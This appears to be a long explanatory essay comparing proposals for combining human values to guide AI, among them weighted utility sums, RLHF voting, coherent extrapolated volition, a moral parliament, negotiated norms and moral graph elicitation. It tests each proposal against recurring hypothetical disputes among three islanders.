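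Abundance would make many threats harmless, because anyone could quickly replace a burnt house or a stolen boat. Threats against irreplaceable things, such as graves and original manuscripts, or against people would still be effective, even when offers of payment no longer were. People with sacred values would be especially vulnerable, since someone who refuses any payment for a grave may concede almost anything else to save it.

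Carrying out even a few threats could do great damage. Forethought calculates that if 1% of all resources went into the worst threats, and bad things counted as much as good ones, the future would lose about 2 percentage points of its value. If bad things counted a hundred times as much, the harm would outweigh all the good done with the other 99%. The numbers are hypothetical, but they give a strong reason to prevent threats even if doing so requires considerable sacrifice.

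Laws already forbid some threats. Threatening violence is often a crime, and courts can refuse to enforce a contract signed under duress. Forethought points out that these laws still permit some threats that destroy value, perhaps because it is hard to draw the line objectively. Suppose Ada says she will change her body unless Cy stops hunting. She is offering a trade if she wanted the change anyway, but making a threat if she only wants to upset Cy, and her words are the same in both cases. Enforcing a rule against threats therefore requires knowing what a person would have done with no prospect of a deal, which is the same information that was missing from moral trade.

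Another approach is to choose a disagreement point that threats affect less. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes a method in which each party names the strategy it would use if there were no agreement, and the outcome of those strategies together becomes the disagreement point. This gives parties a reason to name strategies that hurt the other side. Diffractor looks for less hostile fallbacks but treats the problem as unsolved. Using people's rights as the disagreement point would help with the burial ground, since Ada has no right to dig it up, but it wouldn't help against a threat to do something spiteful but permitted.

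*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* proposes ways to make failed bargaining less destructive without changing how much anyone concedes. In one, an agent designs a successor, such as an AI system that bargains for it, to care slightly more about a new goal than about the original one. Anyone making a threat would then aim it at the new goal. If Cy's representative cared slightly more about a worthless statue than about the graves, Ada would threaten the statue, and if the talks failed she would smash it and leave the graves alone. This could work only if she believed the representative really cared about the statue and Cy let it make the decisions. It would not work if Cy bargained in person, because Cy cannot simply decide to care more about a statue than about the graves.

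## Judging proposals to aggregate human values

Bargaining requires parties who can meet, offer each other something and keep their word. Many proposals for value aggregation have a more ambitious goal, a single procedure that combines everyone's values, including those of people who will never meet, into one decision. Most of the recent ones concern what an AI should do on behalf of many people. The proposals are easier to compare when they are all applied to the same disputes.

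Ada and Bo each want equally strongly to be the most admired composer. A change to Ada's body is worth 4 to her and −6 to Cy. Bo and Cy each value sole custody of an island at 6 and shared custody at 1. Bo would gain 5 from building on a burial ground, and Cy will not allow that for any compensation.

### Adding up utilities

The simplest proposal gives each person's utility a weight and chooses the outcome with the highest weighted total. The best argument for it is a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi, the economist who wanted to exclude malicious preferences from the total. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) sets out the theorem's assumptions as researchers apply them to an AI that serves many people.

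- Each person ranks gambles consistently enough for expected utility to represent the ranking.
- The AI ranks gambles in the same consistent way.
- Everyone has the same beliefs about how likely things are.
- If everyone prefers one gamble to another, so does the AI.

The AI's utility must then be a weighted sum of the people's utilities, with the same weights for every outcome.

A coin toss shows why adding people's utilities works and other formulas, such as multiplying them, do not. Suppose one outcome is worth 4 to Ada and 0 to Bo, and another is worth 0 to Ada and 4 to Bo. A fair coin toss between the two outcomes is worth 2 to each person. An AI that ranks gambles by expected utility must value the toss at the average of the two outcomes' values. Adding meets this requirement because both outcomes and the toss total 4. Multiplying gives 0 for each outcome but 4 for the toss, so it fails.

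The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Equal weights lead to a ban on Ada's change, as before, but if her utility counts twice, the total is 8 − 6 = 2 and she may go ahead. Both weightings satisfy every assumption. Harsanyi defended equal weights by imagining someone who doesn't know which person they will become and considers each equally likely. That is a good argument for impartiality, but equal weights are meaningful only if people's utilities are already on a common scale, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

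Designers also have to decide which preferences to include in the sum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the theorem applies most naturally to "welfare preferences", which concern only a person's own life. Cy's −6 counts only if the sum also includes preferences about other people's lives. Designers therefore decide whether such nosy preferences count before adding anything up, possibly without noticing.

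Judging by totals has an odd result for the island. The total is 6 if Bo gets custody and 6 if Cy does, and a fair lottery has an expected total of 3 + 3 = 6. A planner who cares only about the total has no reason to toss a coin instead of handing the island to a friend. The same applies to the contest between the composers, where the total is the same whoever wins.

Cy's refusal to accept any risk to the graves violates the first assumption, as it violated Nash's. Any number the planner entered for the graves would be the planner's own, not Cy's.

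Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that anyone would build an impartial planner of this kind. Developers depend on investors and governments, and whoever controlled such a system might put their own values in place of everyone else's. People who already expect to lose when values are aggregated would have good reason to fear this.

### Votes on what a shared AI should say

Companies already combine people's preferences when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. When many people give feedback, this amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each alternative a voter ranks below it. The rule uses only the order of each person's preferences, so a mild dislike can have the same effect as a strong one.

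In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) argues from Sen's theorem that no democratic method of training AI on human feedback can respect the private ethical preferences of more than one of the people giving feedback. The paper's example has two people giving feedback, A and B, and three possible statements about a political party.

| Statement | A's ranking | B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
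| The party is fascist | 2nd | 3rd |
| The party is not fascist | 3rd | 1st |
| It's complicated | 1st | 2nd |

Mishra lets B's preference decide both between "complicated" and "fascist" and between "not fascist" and "complicated". Sen's theorem requires two people with a protected choice each, but here B has both. This assignment produces no contradiction, because B ranks "not fascist" first, "complicated" second and "fascist" last, and that order fits the only preference A and B share, for "complicated" over "fascist". The same rankings do produce Sen's cycle if A decides between "fascist" and "not fascist" while B decides between "not fascist" and "complicated". A then puts "fascist" above "not fascist", B puts "not fascist" above "complicated", and both prefer "complicated" to "fascist".

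Even with that correction, a shared model's statements about a party to millions of users are not A's private business in the way that the colour of A's walls is. In a private version of the example, A and B would each have their own copy of the model and choose its output. A conflict like Sen's could then arise if each cared more about the other's choice than about their own, as some people might well do with politics. Mishra's other example, a student who would prefer not to encounter language they consider racist, is closer to what Sen had in mind. Separate settings could satisfy that student, unless classmates objected to the settings.

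Mishra sensibly recommends that developers publish the voting rules they use and build models for particular groups of users. The paper also concludes that any model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. This stronger claim doesn't follow from Sen's theorem, which shows only that for some combinations of preferences, no procedure can satisfy all of the theorem's conditions.

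### Which compromises people prefer

Adding is one of several ways to combine numbers, and most people may not think it the fairest. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared adding with multiplying, which Nash used to choose a bargain. They asked adults in the United States to imagine a health department choosing between three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size, and to pick the "best compromise". Depending on the version, the proposals shortened waits, shortened journeys, lengthened lives or cut the cost of a medical visit.

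In one case, a proposal saved two groups $101 a visit and the third group $1, while another saved each group $51. Adding the savings favors the first proposal, 203 to 153, but multiplying them favors the second, 132,651 to 10,201. The two methods disagreed in only 162 of the 19,657 cases that the researchers generated from the amounts 1, 51 and 101.

The researchers tested 18 of these cases. Some participants saw a chart in which a larger area meant a higher total, some saw one in which a larger volume meant a higher product, some saw both, and some saw neither. Each condition produced 216 answers.

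| Charts shown | Chose the highest product | Chose the highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 73% | 11% |
| None | 54% | 17% |

Random guessing would have put each figure at about 33%. The first row is the most persuasive, because the area chart should have helped the total. The last row is less reliable, because many people were probably struggling with the numbers. When the total and the product favoured the same proposal, only 42% of answers without charts chose it.

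This is good evidence that Americans prefer the product for sharing out benefits, but it doesn't show how they would settle a dispute like Ada and Cy's. Every group in the experiment gained something from every proposal, and no group minded what another received. Moore and colleagues also measured all gains from a fixed starting point, so participants never had to consider what would happen without an agreement, though the outcome without one can decide such a dispute.

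### Coherent extrapolated volition

A different approach changes the preferences before combining them. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI act on the wishes people would share if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. In a simple case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helpful AI gives him box B.

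In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI finds that Fred's real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing and which he hopes to outgrow, so it leaves out his wish to kill Steve. Harsanyi would also have left it out, but on the planner's authority rather than by Fred's own standard. Leaving out desires that people themselves reject might also end Ada and Bo's rivalry if either of them wished they cared less about being first, but it would not help if both were proud of their ambition.

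The AI then looks for coherence, meaning strong agreement without strong opposition. A firm, clear wish held by 10% of people might block a weak, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something requires less agreement than steering everyone towards a particular future. Where people's wishes diverge, the AI leaves options open and waits for them to decide.

Yudkowsky's later Arbital article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, illustrates what this means in practice. In the article's examples, an AI should stop a rogue machine from turning people into paperclips because nearly everyone would want it to. People disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should let them choose their own.

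The pizza example works because few people care what strangers put on their pizza, but Cy is like someone who wants nobody anywhere to eat pineapple on pizza. If the AI finds no agreement and leaves options open by doing nothing, it favours whoever the existing rules favour. Ada changes her body and Cy loses, unless a ban is already in force, in which case Ada loses.

Arbital gives minorities some protection by drawing on a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which each party has limited influence and can use much of it on the issue it cares about most. Animal-rights activists would not need to control the AI to protect animals, because few other people would strongly want to harm animals once everyone was rich. That seems right about animals, but the same rule would let Cy stop people from getting new bodies if Cy objected passionately and most people who wanted one only thought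 it might be fun.

A large, determined majority could also overrule Ada. Yudkowsky admits that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refuses to prevent this by building in a list of rights, because he guesses that at least three of any ten he wrote would be wrong. A "Last Judge" could inspect the predicted result and switch the AI off, but could not change the result. When one reader felt uncomfortable about such outcomes but could not say why, Yudkowsky suggested that the reader thought some things were wrong whatever anyone thinks of them, and replied that an AI could learn of such rights only from the people who believe in them. A right that only a minority recognises may therefore be overruled, which someone who holds a value sacred could hardly accept, even if the vote is hypothetical.

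The proposal offers little help on the island. Yudkowsky's design would not start with an answer to whether Germany or France should have Alsace-Lorraine, and Arbital suggests a coin toss when two people want different drinks and the helper can bring only one. A coin toss may be as good as anything for Bo and Cy, but it doesn't depend on working out what they would want if they knew more and thought faster.

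Yudkowsky treated parts of the essay as obsolete within two days of writing them. In the revised view, the AI's first task is to work out what procedure people would want. That procedure might be entirely different from the one in the essay, and it might not keep the rules about coherence. The revision makes early mistakes easier to correct, but it also leaves the proposal with no settled answer to any of the islanders' disputes.

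People might still accept the procedure in advance. Arbital compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree to let experiments decide. The comparison is weaker for values because both physicists expect a single right answer. If Cy suspects that reflection will make most people sympathetic to Ada, agreeing to the procedure feels much like giving in.

### The moral parliament

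Bostrom (2009) introduced the parliamentary model, which he called a kind of metaphor, as a way for one person to act when unsure which moral theory is true. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops it in more detail. Each theory is given delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain, trade votes and then vote, all while acting as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote. Even a small group can therefore affect the result, which gives everyone a reason to look for compromises.

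In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She gives 40% credence to a theory that counts only human welfare, 30% to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a rule against eating pork. Pork pie suits the theory she finds most likely. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose lentil curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes. Ada and Cy have no such compromise unless someone can design a body that Ada finds extraordinary and Cy still considers human.

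A parliament of people would work differently from one inside Kira's head. Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but then pick the option with the most votes. This works because the delegates are imaginary and need never find out. People would notice, so a real parliament has to actually hold the lottery or let the largest group win.

Suppose the three islanders hold an honest lottery, with one vote each on every matter, and people vote only where they have a stake. Ada then has an even chance of being allowed to change her body, and Bo has an even chance of getting the island. But Bo doesn't mind what Ada does and Ada doesn't mind who gets the island, so they can trade votes, which raises each one's chance to two-thirds. On average, Ada then gets about 2.7 instead of 2, Bo gets 4 instead of 3, and Cy gets −2 instead of 0. Cy could give up the island in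 return for Bo's vote against Ada, which would cut her chance to one-third. Ada's freedom to decide about her own body would then depend on what Bo will do to get an island she doesn't care about.

The parliament handles extreme claims better than a sum does. Delegates gain no power by declaring that the stakes are infinite, so Cy could not take over every decision by invoking the graves. But Cy could lose the vote on the graves. Someone who accepts no risk to the graves would have to trade away everything else to protect them, and might still fail.

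Newberry and Ord acknowledge that separate votes could lead the parliament back to an option it had already rejected. If one of three equal groups ranks the options *A*, *B*, *C*, another ranks them *B*, *C*, *A*, and the third ranks them *C*, *A*, *B*, then two-thirds prefer *A* to *B*, two-thirds prefer *B* to *C*, and two-thirds prefer *C* to *A*. The parliament could vote to move from *C* to *B*, from *B* to *A*, and then back to *C*. Deciding everything at once would avoid this and allow more trades, but nobody could work out the result.

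Thomas Cederborg raised the most serious objection to the lottery, and Yudkowsky accepted it in a 2023 note on Arbital. Suppose 1% of people want everyone else to live in a hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a heaven is good. If a random person decides, the expected value for the others is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than the zero they would get from a future containing nothing for them. The 1% can therefore demand all the resources in return for leaving the others alone. A law against threats would not help, because these people want the hell itself and aren't just threatening it to win concessions.

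One reader of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a post about this flaw, suggested forbidding any outcome that includes someone who doesn't consent to be there. This rule would keep people out of hell, but read literally, it would also let Cy veto any world in which Ada has changed her body, and let Ada veto any world in which she can't. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that the problem comes from the idea of an AI that does what a group wants, not just from using a parliament. That is at least partly true for nosy preferences, because each person gets some power over all the others, and the procedure has to limit that power somehow.

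### Agreeing on norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI follow standards for its particular role, negotiated by the people it affects, instead of working out what everyone prefers and maximising it. A self-driving car would obey the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would serve its user without harming anyone else. Many AI systems with different purposes could then operate side by side. The researchers expect people to agree on such standards far more easily than on one scale for ranking all outcomes, much as people with different ideas of utopia might agree on a short list of prohibitions.

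Norms suit sacred values better than sums do, because nobody has to assign a number to what is sacred. Most people might enjoy an AI that writes stories based on copyrighted work, but a norm could still let the copyright holders refuse. A norm could also give Cy the right to refuse any use of the burial ground, though this would conflict with a similar right for Bo if Bo's religion required a shrine there.

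Norms can also settle who gets the island, for example by awarding it to the family that lived there first or by requiring a lottery. But Bo and Cy can already see who would win under most rules, so they would argue about the rule instead of the island. They would more easily agree on a rule for places nobody has claimed yet. Norms can stop the composers from sabotaging each other's concerts, but one of them will still come second.

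The proposal is least helpful where people can't agree on a norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an AI could follow norms people would agree to if they negotiated, and that people can often use separate AI systems. They consider disagreement dangerous mainly when one person's system has large effects on others. Ada and Cy disagree about whether Ada's new body has such effects. Ada thinks it has no real effect on Cy, while Cy thinks it wrongs everyone. Some versions of the proposal require norms that nobody could reasonably reject. Cy rejects a norm that lets Ada go ahead, so whether those versions allow it depends on whether Cy is being reasonable.

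Even so, this is probably the most promising of the four approaches for residual conflicts. It can protect a body or a grave with a rule, without first working out how much everyone minds. But the protection depends on which rules people adopt, and a society that shared Cy's views could just as easily negotiate a norm against new bodies.

### Asking people what lies behind their preferences

More recent proposals would gather more information about people's values before combining them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference rankings leave out people's reasons, and that written principles such as "be helpful" leave too much open to interpretation. It recommends "thick models of value", which record why something matters to someone and how it relates to their other values. These models should separate lasting values from passing tastes, addictions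 and political slogans.

The best-developed example is moral graph elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult choice, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people first suggested, for example, telling her that the Bible forbids it. After reflection, they said they would pay attention to whether she could talk to mentors she trusts and connect the choice to her own faith. Participants then judged whether a person becomes wiser in moving from one value to another, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph to identify the wisest values. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

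Interviews like these could be very useful for separating ends from means. Ada might discover that she cares more about her music lasting than about ranking above Bo, and then they would have no conflict. But the abortion example shows that this method can also hide disagreement. People agreed to some extent on how to advise the girl, which is a different question from whether abortion is wrong or should be legal. Someone who believes the Bible forbids abortion can agree that the girl should talk to a mentor without giving up that belief.

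The definition of a value also matters, because if the interviewer treats the wish to be first as a mere taste, or Cy's conviction as a slogan, the conflict is left out of the record even though Ada, Bo and Cy still want the same things. Edelman and colleagues want their models to avoid imposing any one idea of a good life, and describe the approach as still mostly theoretical. They also leave open how to stop negotiators from falsely claiming to act on principle, which already makes it hard to tell sacred values from bargaining poses.

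### The islanders under each proposal

The results below assume equal weights or votes, no filter on preferences, and that everyone's wants survive reflection.

| Proposal | First place | Ada's body | The island | The burial ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Either composer, since the totals are equal | Banned, −2 | Bo, Cy or a lottery, all worth 6 | Depends on the number the planner gives Cy's loss |
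| Coherent extrapolated volition | Left to the audience | No agreement, so existing rules decide | Undecided, or a coin toss | No agreement, so existing rules decide |
| Parliament with a lottery | Can award prizes but not admiration | Even chance, before any vote trading | Even chance, before any vote trading | Even chance that Bo builds, unless Cy buys him off |
| Agreed norms | Fair rules, but one still loses | Allowed if the norm treats bodies as private | Whoever the agreed rule favours | Protected if the norm forbids digging |
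| Moral graph | May reveal a want both can satisfy | Follows the value people judge wiser | No rule for choosing a custodian | Explains why the graves matter, but sets no rule |

No proposal gives both composers what they want, or gives both claimants the island. Depending on the method, Ada's result ranges from a ban to complete freedom, although her wants and Cy's are the same in every row. A designer who picks one of these methods because it seems neutral is still choosing between Ada and Cy.

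### Signs that a proposal has assumed a conflict away

- **All its examples involve things people could share or copy.** Savings on medical visits and pizza toppings reveal nothing about the island.
- **Each person's utility depends only on what that person gets.** Cy's objection then has no place in the formula.
- **The losers receive compensation, but nobody explains what it consists of.** Under abundance, money won't do.
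- **It relies on people agreeing after reflection and has no plan for when they don't.** "Leave options open" is a plan only if someone has decided who may act in the meantime.
- **The result depends on a word like "harm", "private" or "reasonable" that the proposal doesn't define.** The parties will probably disagree about that word.
- **It replaces the disputed question with an easier one.** Agreement on how to advise someone doesn't settle what the law should allow.
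- **A small change to the weights or the default reverses the decision.** Whoever set them has decided the dispute.
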